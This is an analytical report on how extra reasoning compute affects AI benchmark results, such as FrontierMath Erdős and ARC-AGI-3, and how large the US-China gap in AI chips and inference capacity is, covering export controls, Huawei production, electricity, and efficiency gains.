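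Extra thinking time can substitute for training compute only over a limited range, which Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many* describes as "often a few orders of magnitude". Ruiloba Portilla grouped models by the half-year of their release and found that in every group, scores levelled off as token use rose. In most groups, the models that used the most tokens did not score highest. On most of the tests, however, newer models could use more tokens before their scores levelled off.

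The report's only direct comparison of open-weight models at several reasoning budgets uses OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, each at low, medium and high effort. OpenAI used nine times as much compute to train the larger one. Both usually scored higher when they reasoned for longer, and the larger model stayed ahead at every token budget. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, each extra token raised the larger model's score about five times as much as the smaller one's. On tau2-bench, which tests agents in simulated customer service, the smaller model gained more per token. Ruiloba Portilla suggests the smaller model could already handle the easier problems, and finds the larger model's advantage per token was greatest on the harder tests.

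This comparison is weak evidence, because each model's rate of improvement comes from only three effort settings. If the pattern holds more widely, a state that can afford to run only small public models is at a disadvantage on hard work, because its models start with lower scores and improve less with each extra token.

### What extra spending bought in 2026

The FrontierMath Erdős benchmark gives an unusually clean comparison of spending and results, because it fixes the budget in advance and has a very reliable checker. It uses 68 of the hundreds of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who catalogues them, chose problems that were still open in August 2026 and whose solution would merit a paper in a leading journal. The model has to write its proof or disproof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step. It gets one attempt at each problem,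 with a limit of $300 and 72 hours.

Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that Astra solved two of the 68 problems, for $218 and $247, with a $300 limit per attempt. Four other closed models solved none. Epoch's software mistakenly charged Astra at an older model's lower prices, so attempts that stopped at the limit had cost between $545 and $572. The count of two excludes a third problem, which Astra solved for $405. Nearly doubling the budget therefore raised the number of solved problems from two to three, although the model might have worked differently if it had received accurate cost figures.

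Epoch AI then made many more attempts with larger budgets and different agent set-ups. The original run had solved two problems for about $20,000, and the further attempts brought the total to five for more than $220,000. The average cost per solution rose from about $10,000 to $44,000.

Astra solved two of the five problems on every attempt, so extra attempts mattered only for the other three. It solved one of these three in two of four attempts, for $405 and $1,384, and each of the other two in one of three attempts, for $363 and $617. If its chance of solving such a problem is really one in three per attempt, it would succeed at least once 70 per cent of the time with three attempts and 98 per cent with ten.

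The 172 failures on the other 56 problems could mean that Astra had no chance of solving them, or only a very small one. If every attempt had a 0.5 per cent chance of success, all 172 would still fail about 42 per cent of the time. But with that chance per attempt, Astra would need 138 attempts to have an even chance of solving a single problem, which would cost more than $41,000 even at $300 each.

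Successful attempts also often repeated the same arguments. After a first look, Adamczewski and Bloom judged that the two disproofs of one conjecture were essentially the same and that six disproofs of another contained only three distinct arguments.

Requiring a formal proof may also hide some of Astra's ability, because a model can find a correct argument and then run out of money translating it into Lean, which can cost more than finding the argument. When an OpenAI model disproved another of Erdős's conjectures earlier in 2026, the written proof was 18 pages long, and a later formal version was 1.2 million lines of code.

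By 29 October, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, many of them in a single OpenAI release of more than 700 proofs. Astra had failed to solve at least twelve of the 17 in Epoch's first attempts. A better model, a larger budget or human guidance could each explain the later solutions.

On some tasks, more reasoning lowers the cost. ARC Prize, a foundation that tests AI systems on unfamiliar puzzles, ran Astra at six effort settings on ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based games that come without instructions. It used two harnesses, the software that connects the model to the game. Its standard harness keeps only the notes the model selects to carry forward. The other uses OpenAI's features to preserve the model's earlier reasoning and compress long histories. The table gives the scores and the cost of each whole run, from ARC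 Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

| Effort setting | Score, standard harness | Cost | Score, OpenAI's memory features | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

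The maximum thinking setting cost the least in both harnesses. A model that works out a game's rules early probably needs fewer moves, and so fewer calls, to finish it. A state that chose a low setting to save compute would have spent more on these games and, in the standard harness, scored much lower.

The harness mattered more than the effort setting. At maximum effort, OpenAI's memory features raised the score from 62.7 to 98.6 per cent and cut the cost by a third. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* reports that the same kind of change roughly tripled the score of the older GPT-5.6 Sol and reduced its output tokens. A state with many chips but poor agent software could easily get less from a model than a state with fewer chips and better software.

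Results on ARC Prize's older tests, which consist of separate puzzles, look more like the plateaus elsewhere. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* reports that a model's scores typically level off as it thinks longer. In 2025, GPT-5 scored 9.9 per cent on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles at $0.73 each, while xAI's Grok 4 scored about 16 per cent at $2 to $4, according to The Decoder's *Grok 4 edges out GPT-5 in complex reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI*. Price alone doesn't explain the gap, because these are different models. By July 2026, ARC Prize had recorded 60.4 per cent on the same test for the open-weight Kimi K3.

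### What a richer state gets from the same weights

Ord expects extra inference to help most when a solution can be objectively verified, as in some mathematics and programming. He also expects it to help with methodical work that takes people a long time, because a long task leaves more room for useful thought. The Erdős problems and much software engineering fit this description.

Extra reasoning helps much less when a question depends on a particular fact. Villalobos and Atkinson excluded tasks that need specific knowledge from their main estimate, since a model can't work out a date it never learned. Looking things up works better. In Epoch AI's 2025 tests, the only system that could search the web solved 14 FrontierMath problems that no other system solved. When nobody can score the results reliably, as with drafting a speech, a state can generate a hundred versions but still needs a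 person to choose among them.

For work whose results can be checked, the formula shows the benefit of having more chips. Suppose State A has ten times as many chips as State B and can make fifty attempts at each of a thousand problems, while State B can make five. Both run the same public model, and the attempts are independent.

| Chance of success per attempt | Solved by State B (5 attempts each) | Solved by State A (50 attempts each) |
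|---|---|---|
| 50% | 969 | 1,000 |
| 20% | 672 | 1,000 |
| 5% | 226 | 923 |
| 1% | 49 | 395 |
| 0.1% | 5 | 49 |
| 0% | 0 | 0 |

State A gains almost nothing on the easiest problems. It gains most in absolute terms on the 5 per cent problems, where it solves about 700 more than State B. On the hardest problems it solves nearly ten times as many as State B, but still very few.

Real problem sets include problems from all these rows, which shrinks the advantage. GPT-5 solved 35 per cent of the FrontierMath problems with two runs and 45 per cent with sixteen, so eight times the compute let it solve less than a third more problems.

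State B can also make fifty attempts at each of a hundred of the problems, ignore the rest, and do as well as State A on those hundred. The most expensive Erdős solution cost $1,384, which almost any state could have paid, and so could a small group with a single harmful aim.

State A's advantage is that it can give each task more thinking time and still run many copies. Spending $300 on each of a million tasks a day would cost about $110 billion a year, which few states could pay, and the chips doing this work could not run other copies.

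Plateaus help State B, because once it has enough compute to reach one, State A gains nothing by letting the model reason longer. They help less if newer models keep improving over longer stretches of reasoning, as most of Ruiloba Portilla's tests suggest. A state with enough compute to reach the plateau on today's public models might then not have enough to reach it on the next ones.

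## How large is the gap in compute, and will it last?

Most published estimates give the United States between five and ten times as much AI computing power as China. The most recent is on Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* page. Epoch AI combined customs records with data on domestic production, and reported in October 2026 that 72 per cent of the world's AI compute since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including the chips China makes itself.

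Analysts usually count different kinds of chips in H100-equivalents, which weight each chip by its peak arithmetic speed relative to Nvidia's H100. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimated in April 2026 that Chinese companies had access to 2.8 million H100-equivalents, while the leading chip designers had produced about 20 million in total. The AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins*, by the group that wrote the AI 2027 scenario, put the 2024 shares of compute at 75 per cent for the United States, 15 for China and 10 for everyone else. In late 2026, 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice and publishes on AI risk, wrote that the United States had "roughly 16 times" China's AI computing power.

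| Source | Date of estimate | United States | China | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | 2024 | 75% | 15% | 5 |
| RAND | early 2025 | 77% | 12% | 6.4 |
| ChinaTalk | April 2026 | at most 17.2 million H100-equivalents | 2.8 million | at most 6.1 |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | 72% | 10% | 7.2 |
| 80,000 Hours | late 2026 | not given | not given | 16 |

The counts differ partly because they include different chips. Epoch AI assigns chips to the country where they end up. ChinaTalk also includes chips abroad that Chinese companies rent remotely, about one million H100-equivalents. Without those, its total falls to 1.8 million, or 9 per cent of the world's stock, which is close to Epoch AI's 10 per cent. The two counts aren't independent, though, because ChinaTalk took its figures for Nvidia's legal sales and Huawei's output from Epoch AI.

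The figure of 16 is harder to explain, because 80,000 Hours gives no derivation and none of the other counts produces it. Part of the explanation may be that the gap widened during 2026. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship 23 million H100-equivalents that year, more than the world had at the start of it, and Huawei to produce 880,000. If China also smuggles in about 300,000, as ChinaTalk estimates it did in 2025, and buys nothing legally, it would get about 1.2 million from Huawei and smuggling combined.

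China: 1.8 + 0.9 + 0.3 = 3.0 million

World: 20 + 23 + 0.9 ≈ 44 million

If the United States still holds 72 per cent of the total, it has about 32 million H100-equivalents, or ten to eleven times as much compute as China. The true ratio could be higher because this leaves out other designers' chips, and Google's alone reached 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. A ratio of sixteen is possible for the end of 2026, but seven is better supported for the stock built up since 2022.

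### Where China's chips come from

ChinaTalk built its total from four sources.

| Source of compute | Median, H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Chips from Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

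Most of the legal purchases were chips that Nvidia designed to fit American export rules. When Washington restricted the A100 in October 2022, Nvidia sold China the A800 and H800, which had slower links to other chips. Washington restricted those a year later, and Nvidia released the H20, which had about 15 per cent of the H200's arithmetic speed but high memory bandwidth. Chinese buyers bought about 1.5 million H20s before sales stopped in April 2025.

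Chip smuggling is hard to measure because everyone involved hides it. ChinaTalk ran a simulation for 2025 that drew the uncertain inputs at random 200,000 times and got a median of 312,000 H100-equivalents. News of a plot by executives of the server maker Supermicro to sell $2.6 billion of Nvidia chips to China had raised that median by 30 per cent, from 240,000. Epoch AI's median for all smuggling through 2025 is 660,000, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Trade records support an estimate of roughly that size. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

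Huawei accounts for more than three-quarters of the compute from Chinese companies. These chips are only loosely domestic, because Huawei's best chip of 2025 contained processors from TSMC in Taiwan and memory from South Korean makers, according to a teardown that Epoch AI cites.

Renting is the largest source and the least certain. The biggest unknown, according to ChinaTalk, is a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, involving Oracle, an American cloud company, and ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. ChinaTalk says Chinese companies probably can't use rented chips for large-scale training because of the delay over long distances. But 80,000 Hours describes four Chinese engineers who flew from Beijing to Malaysia in 2025 with suitcases full of hard drives, planning to train a model on about 300 rented servers and fly home with it. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten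 Chinese AI model development* reports that Moonshot AI rents its training compute and prefers overseas providers.

ChinaTalk's second article titled *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, by Nick Corvino, calculates how many chips are needed for the work that Chinese models do. The minimum is about 558,000 H100-equivalents. Corvino reaches 2.8 million by assuming that the whole fleet is 20 per cent busy, a rate based on conversations and the range others had proposed. At 40 per cent the same method would give 1.4 million, and at 10 per cent 5.6 million. The agreement between the two articles therefore depends on the assumed 20 per cent rate.

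In a speech on the website of China's National Data Administration, an official put the country's AI compute at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. One petaflop is a thousand trillion calculations per second, and an H100 manages about one at 16-bit precision or two at 8-bit. The official total would therefore equal about 1.6 million H100s if measured at 16-bit precision, or 0.8 million at 8-bit. Both are below ChinaTalk's figure of 1.8 million for chips inside the country. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) treat public counts of Chinese AI clusters as lower bounds, because the data cover only verified systems and China discloses little about its infrastructure.

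### Other states

Epoch AI's figures leave about 18 per cent for all other countries together, and much of that isn't theirs to use. At the end of 2025, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned about 71 per cent of the world's AI compute, wherever it was located. Chinese customers rented some of the remaining foreign capacity. *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), a National Law Review commentary for export lawyers, reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became top-ten importers of advanced American chips after Washington stopped Chinese companies from buying them. Import figures can therefore greatly overstate the compute available to a country's own ministries and firms.

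A small, rich state can still buy a lot of compute. Chris McGuire writes in *China's AI Chip Deficit* (Council on Foreign Relations) that the United States planned to sell the United Arab Emirates 35,000 GB300 chips in 2025, which he equates to the processing power of half of all the AI chips Huawei made in China that year. At the speed SemiAnalysis measured for DeepSeek V4 Pro, those chips could run about 890,000 copies of the model at once, roughly one for every dozen residents. Few other states have the money, and all of them need US approval to buy the best chips.

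### What H100-equivalents miss about inference

H100-equivalents measure arithmetic speed, but the speed of text generation depends mostly on memory bandwidth. China's 1.5 million H20s count as only 224,000 H100-equivalents, although ChinaTalk considers the H20 arguably better than the H100 at serving models. If each H20 counted as one H100, China's total would rise from 2.8 million to 4.1 million H100-equivalents.

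The same problem affects comparisons between Huawei's newest decode chip, the Ascend 950DT, and Nvidia's B300. Epoch AI assumes that the Ascend, which has no authoritative price, costs $20,000 and that the B300 costs about $40,000.

| Measure | Ascend 950DT | Nvidia B300 | Nvidia's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic at 4 bits, petaflops | 2 | 13.5 | 6.75 times |
| Memory bandwidth, TB per second | 4 | 8 | 2 times |
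| Arithmetic per dollar, teraflops | 0.10 | 0.34 | 3.4 times |
| Bandwidth per dollar, GB per second | 0.2 | 0.2 | none |

A buyer would need almost seven Ascends to match the arithmetic speed of one B300, but only two to match its memory bandwidth, and those two would cost the same as the B300. The bandwidth comparison is the most favourable one for Huawei, and Epoch AI warns that the Ascend's real performance is probably lower than its specifications suggest, because Nvidia's software gets more out of its chips. Nvidia's next generation, Rubin, also widens the bandwidth gap again. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* gives Rubin 19 to 22 TB per second, about five times the Ascend's rate.

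Epoch AI also compared Huawei's total output with Nvidia's by both measures, counting only the chips Huawei could make with Chinese high-bandwidth memory. In arithmetic, Nvidia will produce nearly 200 times as much as Huawei in 2026 and about 100 times as much in 2028. The gap is about a third as large in memory bandwidth, which matters more for generating text, but Nvidia will still produce 71 times as much as Huawei in 2026 and 32 times as much in 2028.

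A better measure of inference doesn't always favour China. In November 2026, Epoch AI published an Inference Performance Index, which accounts for memory and the links between chips as well as arithmetic. Capacity to run agents grew 4.6 times in a year by this index, while 8-bit arithmetic capacity grew 2.6 times. The newest hardware, most of it American-owned, has therefore improved at inference faster than H100-equivalents show. The fortyfold gap between the GB300 and the H200 in the agent benchmark was far larger than the difference in their arithmetic. H100-equivalents understate the inference capacity of China's H20s, but they may understate that of the American stock of new Nvidia racks by even more.

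### Can China make enough chips?

Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million chips in 2026, against Nvidia's 5.9 million. Because each Huawei chip is much weaker, this comes to less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's output in H100-equivalents. McGuire's independent projections from December 2025 were similar. Even when he doubled the highest public estimates of Huawei's production, its share fell from 5 per cent in 2025 to 2 per cent in 2027.

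Huawei's biggest constraint in 2026 is a shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of memory chips stacked beside the processor. Chinese companies bought more than 10 million stacks of foreign HBM before the United States banned HBM sales to China in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects them to use up the last of it in 2026. Of the year's 1.5 million Huawei chips, only about 240,000 will contain Chinese HBM, half will use a slower kind of memory, and the rest will use stockpiled or smuggled HBM.

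Chinese memory makers are expanding quickly, but Huawei will then run into the weakness of its processors. Epoch AI splits the gap in arithmetic output between Nvidia and Huawei into two factors, the ratio of usable memory and the ratio of arithmetic for each gigabyte of memory:

2026: 73 × 2.7 ≈ 200

2028: 11 × 9 ≈ 100

Nvidia's advantage in memory shrinks to about a seventh of its size, but its advantage in arithmetic per gigabyte more than triples. Huawei can't easily close that gap because its manufacturer, SMIC, has no access to the most advanced machines for printing circuits. SMIC's best process fits about 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, compared with 224 million for the TSMC process used for Rubin. Huawei plans to make up for this by using larger packages and, later, by stacking layers of processor. The first stacked Ascend chip should appear in 2030.

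The gap stays large even under assumptions that favour China. If Huawei smuggled in ten times as much HBM in 2028 as China could supply, at a cost of more than $40 billion, its output would reach about 11 per cent of Nvidia's. If Chinese memory production grew 18-fold from the end of 2026, Huawei might make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, which is 12 to 18 per cent of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028. But the United States had only about 14 million in total at the start of 2026, so even if the ratio stayed constant, China could add as much compute in a year as the whole American economy was using a few years earlier.

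Huawei may do better at inference than these totals suggest because it connects many chips into one system. Its Atlas 950 SuperPoD, which it plans to ship in late 2026, links 8,192 chips, compared with 72 in an Nvidia rack. This suits mixture-of-experts models because the chips that share a model's experts exchange only tiny messages, so the lower speed of Huawei's links matters less. But Huawei can't give every pair of chips a full-speed connection, and it doesn't publish the figures needed to judge how well the system works. Even on his most generous assumptions, McGuire expects Huawei to build only about 600 SuperPoDs by 2027, while Nvidia makes almost 300,000 racks.

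### Two governments decide the rest

Chip sales are growing so quickly that recent policy has an outsized effect on each country's total. Epoch AI finds that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. At a steady rate of that size, chips from the last twelve months make up 60 per cent of all the compute ever sold:

1 − 1 ÷ 2.5 = 0.6

A country can close much of the gap with one year of access to new chips, and it falls behind almost as fast if it loses that access.

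In December 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would let Nvidia sell the H200 to China. The H200 does arithmetic as fast as the H100 and has more memory bandwidth. McGuire calculated that three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than its own chipmakers could produce in any year before 2028 or 2029. They would also have doubled China's total computing power, as estimated by ChinaTalk. According to 80,000 Hours, however, Beijing wanted to protect its own chip industry and told its AI companies to hold off on buying them. Chinese firms instead bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards, meant for gaming and design, that fall just below the export limits. The size of the gap in 2026 therefore depends partly on a decision that the Chinese government could reverse.

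Differences in income might preserve some of the gap even if both governments lifted their restrictions. McGuire reports that American cloud companies were investing seven times as much in AI data centres as their Chinese competitors. He attributes this mainly to the chip shortage and says the difference will grow. Epoch AI's revenue figures suggest that demand matters too, since China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. With so little income, they might not buy seven times as many chips even if they could. But better chips might also bring them more customers, so we can't tell from the revenue figures how much of the shortfall is due to export controls.

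On 16 November 2026, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) introduced a rule restricting Chinese companies' ability to rent advanced chips in data centres anywhere in the world, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if it knows the site will give a company based in China, or one with a Chinese parent, more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", a regulatory measure of arithmetic speed. The threshold equals about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil need licences in any case. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a law firm's summary, notes that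 recipients with American headquarters are exempt if they report monthly. This will probably shift more of the region's capacity to American owners.

Data centres that already serve Chinese companies must get permission by 17 February 2027, and BIS will decide case by case, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). If BIS refused every request, ChinaTalk's total for China would drop by more than a third, from 2.8 to 1.8 million H100-equivalents. The South Korean broadcaster SBS reports in *미국 칩 규제 강화, 중국 AI모델 개발에 직격탄* that Moonshot AI has already pulled out of a $150 million deal for Nvidia chips in Indonesia. A person who knows Moonshot's operations told Reuters that capacity in China couldn't make up for losing all overseas access, and that the time between its major models could double to a year or more.

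The rule will probably hurt training more than inference. Training a large model takes thousands of closely connected chips, while 750 chips could handle about 38,000 conversations at once at the rate Atlas Cloud reported for DeepSeek. A Chinese company that rented just under the limit from many unconnected data centres might keep a large inference service going. BIS adds up linked sites and counts access through intermediaries, so this would work only if the sites were truly separate. The rule also exempts commercial recommendation systems, such as those social media companies use.

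The rule may not survive in its present form either. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), another law firm's analysis, points out that BIS previously advised that selling computing capacity as a service fell outside its export rules, and backed a bill in Congress to change that. BIS now claims that its existing rules have prohibited renting to Chinese companies since 2023. If a court rejected that view, or the next administration dropped the rule, China could regain its largest source of compute within months. According to Tom's Hardware, Bloomberg has reported surplus computing capacity in Asia, which could make it easier for governments and firms in the countries that host the chips to rent them.

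### Electricity

China has a clear advantage in electric power. The University of Washington's *The Mirror Scarcity* (2026) puts China's installed generating capacity at about 3,400 gigawatts, two and a half times the American total, and says China added 370 gigawatts in 2024. In the United States, connecting a new site to the grid can take eight years.

China needs some of this advantage because its chips use more power for the same work. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia with an estimated 81,000 H100-equivalents and 170 megawatts of power for its computers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had 1.74 million H100-equivalents and 1.9 gigawatts of power at the end of 2025.

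Huawei at Horinger: 81,000 ÷ 170 ≈ 480 H100-equivalents per megawatt

OpenAI: 1,743,000 ÷ 1,900 ≈ 920 H100-equivalents per megawatt

Huawei therefore needs about twice the electricity for the same arithmetic, though the difference in memory bandwidth would be smaller. China would find it harder to make enough chips than to power them. To match the roughly 14 million H100-equivalents that the United States had at the start of 2026, chips as inefficient as Horinger's would need about 30 gigawatts, less than 1 per cent of China's generating capacity.

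Electricity could limit how many chips companies can run in the United States. At OpenAI's ratio, 72 per cent of Nvidia's 2026 output would need about 18 gigawatts of new supply in a single year. Newer chips use less power for each calculation, so the real need is lower, but it comes on top of the power that existing chips use. The AI Futures Project expects the United States to find enough power through 2028 and thinks a later AI boom would favour China. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Weakest Link* similarly concludes that the United States is ahead in data-centre power now but that China may be better placed to expand in the long run. If American chips wait in warehouses for a grid connection, counts of chips sold will overstate the American lead.

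### A crisis over Taiwan

Almost all the most advanced AI chips are made by TSMC in Taiwan, so a blockade or war there would cut off most of the supply. After modelling both a Taiwan crisis and a split between the US and Chinese economies, Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the United States. That figure covers semiconductors in general, including those used in cars, phones and machinery as well as data centres.

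For AI chips alone, the effect would depend on how long the crisis lasted. Both countries would keep the chips they already had, and the American lead would stop growing. SMIC's factories in China could keep supplying Huawei if they could still get materials and spare parts. Suppose American companies held 32 million H100-equivalents when deliveries stopped, as in the estimate for the end of 2026, and China held 3 million. At the one million a year that Huawei might make with Chinese memory in 2028, China would need almost thirty years to catch up. At the 12 to 18 million a year that Epoch AI considers an optimistic figure for 2030, it would need about two years. Existing chips would also wear out, which would favor a country that could still make replacements.

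The AI Futures Project's forecast depends on how strictly Washington enforces its chip controls. With weak enforcement, it expects a slight American lead in 2027 that shrinks to almost nothing by 2030. With strong enforcement, it expects a large lead that lasts until 2035 or later. Epoch AI's newer numbers for Huawei make it look unlikely that the lead will nearly disappear by 2030 unless China also gets many more foreign chips.

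### Whose compute is it?

No American authority controls the 72 per cent. Much of the computing power is divided among companies that compete with one another. According to Epoch AI, at the end of 2025 OpenAI used about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's AI laboratory 1.0 million and SpaceXAI 0.6 million. Their combined total of about 6.1 million was less than a third of the world's 20 million. OpenAI's total alone was more than 60 per cent of ChinaTalk's estimate for all of China, including rented chips.

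Much of this hardware also serves people in other countries. OpenAI has around one billion users worldwide, about three times the population of the United States, and in 2025 it used roughly half its compute for inference. American companies earn money when chips in the United States process a question from Brazil, but the work benefits Brazil. American workers and government agencies therefore get a smaller advantage than the country's lead in computing power suggests.

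The AI Futures Project argues that China could offset its smaller stock of compute by concentrating it. In its scenario, China has 15 per cent of the world's compute and Beijing gathers 10 per cent into one national project, while the leading American company holds 15 to 20 per cent. That company's lead over the Chinese project is then at most two to one, although the United States as a whole has five times China's compute. This looks harder for China on newer figures. The same two-thirds share of ChinaTalk's total for China would have been about 1.9 million H100-equivalents, slightly more than OpenAI had. But a third of that total was rented abroad, and without it China could have gathered only about 1.2 million, the same as Anthropic.

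Concentrating compute helps a country train a model or run a single large research effort, because those depend on the compute in one project. It doesn't increase the number of copies a country can run, and it would leave China with less compute for everything else. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, the 5 per cent outside the national project would have to serve the rest of the Chinese economy, while the United States would have 55 to 60 per cent outside its leading company. The American advantage for ordinary use would grow from five times to eleven or twelve times. Published weights make concentration less necessary for a state willing to use models others have trained.

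A government that can direct its companies may still get chips to its own priorities sooner. Beijing's instruction to avoid the H200 suggests that Chinese firms follow such orders even against their own interests. Washington can stop American companies from selling, as Anthropic found in June 2026, but an American agency that wants to run a million copies of a model ordinarily has to pay like any other customer. Amazon has said it won't have enough capacity to meet customer demand in 2026 or 2027, so the agency would compete with businesses for the same chips.

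## Can efficiency make up for fewer chips?

A state that can't get more chips can still run more copies of a model if each copy needs less from the chips it has. Somala, in *Ban the H20*, a guest essay for ChinaTalk from before Washington stopped H20 sales in April 2025, argued that this could reverse the American lead. He supposed that export controls left China with a fifteenth of America's hardware, but that Chinese models were thirty times as efficient to run:

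30 ÷ 15 = 2

On those numbers, China would run about twice as much inference as the United States, but only if American companies don't get the same saving.

### Where the savings come from

Much of the saving comes from model design. Kimi K3's mixture-of-experts design cuts its arithmetic to roughly a twenty-seventh of what a "dense" model of the same size, one without experts, would need. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) compared open models' results on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, and the cost of running it. Mixture-of-experts models gave the best results for the money at moderate and high cost. Dense models were better value at the lowest accuracy, but their error rate stopped falling at around 40 per cent. Gundlach and colleagues suspect that an expert needs a minimum size to be useful, so splitting up a small model gains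 nothing. They also warn that the mixture-of-experts models were often newer, and better training may explain part of their advantage.

Storing the weights less precisely reduces both memory use and data movement. At 16 bits per parameter, K3's weights would take up 5.6 TB, more than three times the size of Moonshot's mostly 4-bit release, and the chips would have to move that much more data for every token. Rounding the weights can make the model slightly less accurate.

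The KV cache saves computation by reusing earlier results within one conversation. DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention compresses this cache, reducing the memory it needs by over 90 per cent, according to Somala. If memory were the only limit, a server with room for fifty long conversations would then have room for five hundred. Software can also reuse results across conversations. If a thousand agents begin with the same 20,000-token manual, a server that processes the manual once and saves the results handles 20,000 tokens instead of 20 million.

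This takes careful management when the agents run on many machines. According to SemiAnalysis, the software has to send each conversation to the machine that holds its earlier results or move those results to another machine, and long histories overflow from the chips' fast memory into slower memory and disks. Programs that are free to download, such as vLLM, SGLang, LMCache and Mooncake, handle parts of this job.

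Developers can also train a small model on a large model's answers, which is called distillation. The small model needs less memory and arithmetic per token, but it usually has only part of the large model's ability. In January 2025, DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 along with six smaller models trained on R1's output, the largest with 70 billion parameters.

A state that downloads a recent Chinese model therefore gets most of these savings, because the release includes the mixture-of-experts design, the compressed cache and the low-precision weights. It doesn't include tuning for the state's own hardware. Somala reports that DeepSeek used targeted optimisation to run inference on Huawei's Ascend 910C at 60 per cent of the speed of an H100. A ministry with the same chips but without engineers who can do this should expect lower speeds.

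### Ratios and thresholds

R1 was also the main evidence for Somala's thirtyfold figure. He wrote that it cost about 27 times less to run than OpenAI's o1. That is the ratio of the two companies' list prices, $2.19 and $60 per million output tokens, and a price includes the seller's margin, so the difference in computation was probably much smaller. More importantly, anyone could download R1. If American companies run equally efficient models on fifteen times the hardware, the saving cancels out:

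(1 × 30) ÷ (15 × 30) = 1 ÷ 15

Somala notes that Chinese laboratories could withhold future breakthroughs. His argument depends on their doing so, and a laboratory that withheld a breakthrough would also have to stop publishing the models that contain it.

An efficiency method that both sides adopt does not change the ratio between their outputs. Suppose a new technique triples the output of every chip. State A, with its million chips, goes from 12.7 million instances of DeepSeek V4 Pro to about 38 million. State B, with 100,000 chips, goes from 1.27 million to 3.8 million. State A still has ten times as many, and the difference between them has grown from about 11 million instances to 34 million.

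But State B can now do things it couldn't do before, and State A's 38 million copies don't change that. If State B's hospitals, courts and tax offices together need three million copies, it used to have fewer than half that number and now has 800,000 to spare.

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, name these two results of falling cost. The access effect is that a given level of performance requires less investment over time, so more actors can reach it. The performance effect is that a given investment buys more performance over time. Their model treats performance as a function of the money invested in compute. An efficiency improvement raises the whole curve, so both effects come from the same change. The distinction comes from *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (Tucker and colleagues, 2020),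 which drew it for the data needed in training.

Pilz and colleagues wrote about the cost of training. Training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, so almost anyone could afford it. Large investors used the same improvements to train better models, so they reached new capabilities first and kept their lead. Pilz and colleagues note that publishing a model's weights removes the training barrier at once. Applied to inference, their reasoning implies that greater efficiency lowers the number of chips needed for a fixed job (the access effect) and raises the amount of work a fixed number of chips can do (the performance effect).

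They also give conditions that favour one effect or the other. Some applications have a performance ceiling. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99 per cent accuracy since the early 2000s, and further improvement is worth almost nothing, so latecomers catch up. In direct competition, such as financial trading, a small advantage can bring a very large reward. If the models of two states trade against each other, tripling the efficiency of both leaves the poorer one at the same relative disadvantage. A state translating its laws into four languages has no opponent and needs only enough copies of the model to finish the job.

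### How long the poorer state waits

For a job of fixed size, the access effect turns a gap in chips into a delay. Suppose State A has just become able to do a job that takes all its chips, and State B has a tenth as many. State B can do the same job once each of its chips does ten times as much work. If efficiency improves by a constant factor each year, the gain after several years is that factor multiplied by itself once for each year, and setting this equal to the ratio of chips gives:

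delay in years = ln(ratio) ÷ ln(yearly efficiency gain)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. For a tenfold gap:

at 3 times a year: 2.30 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 2.1 years, or 25 months

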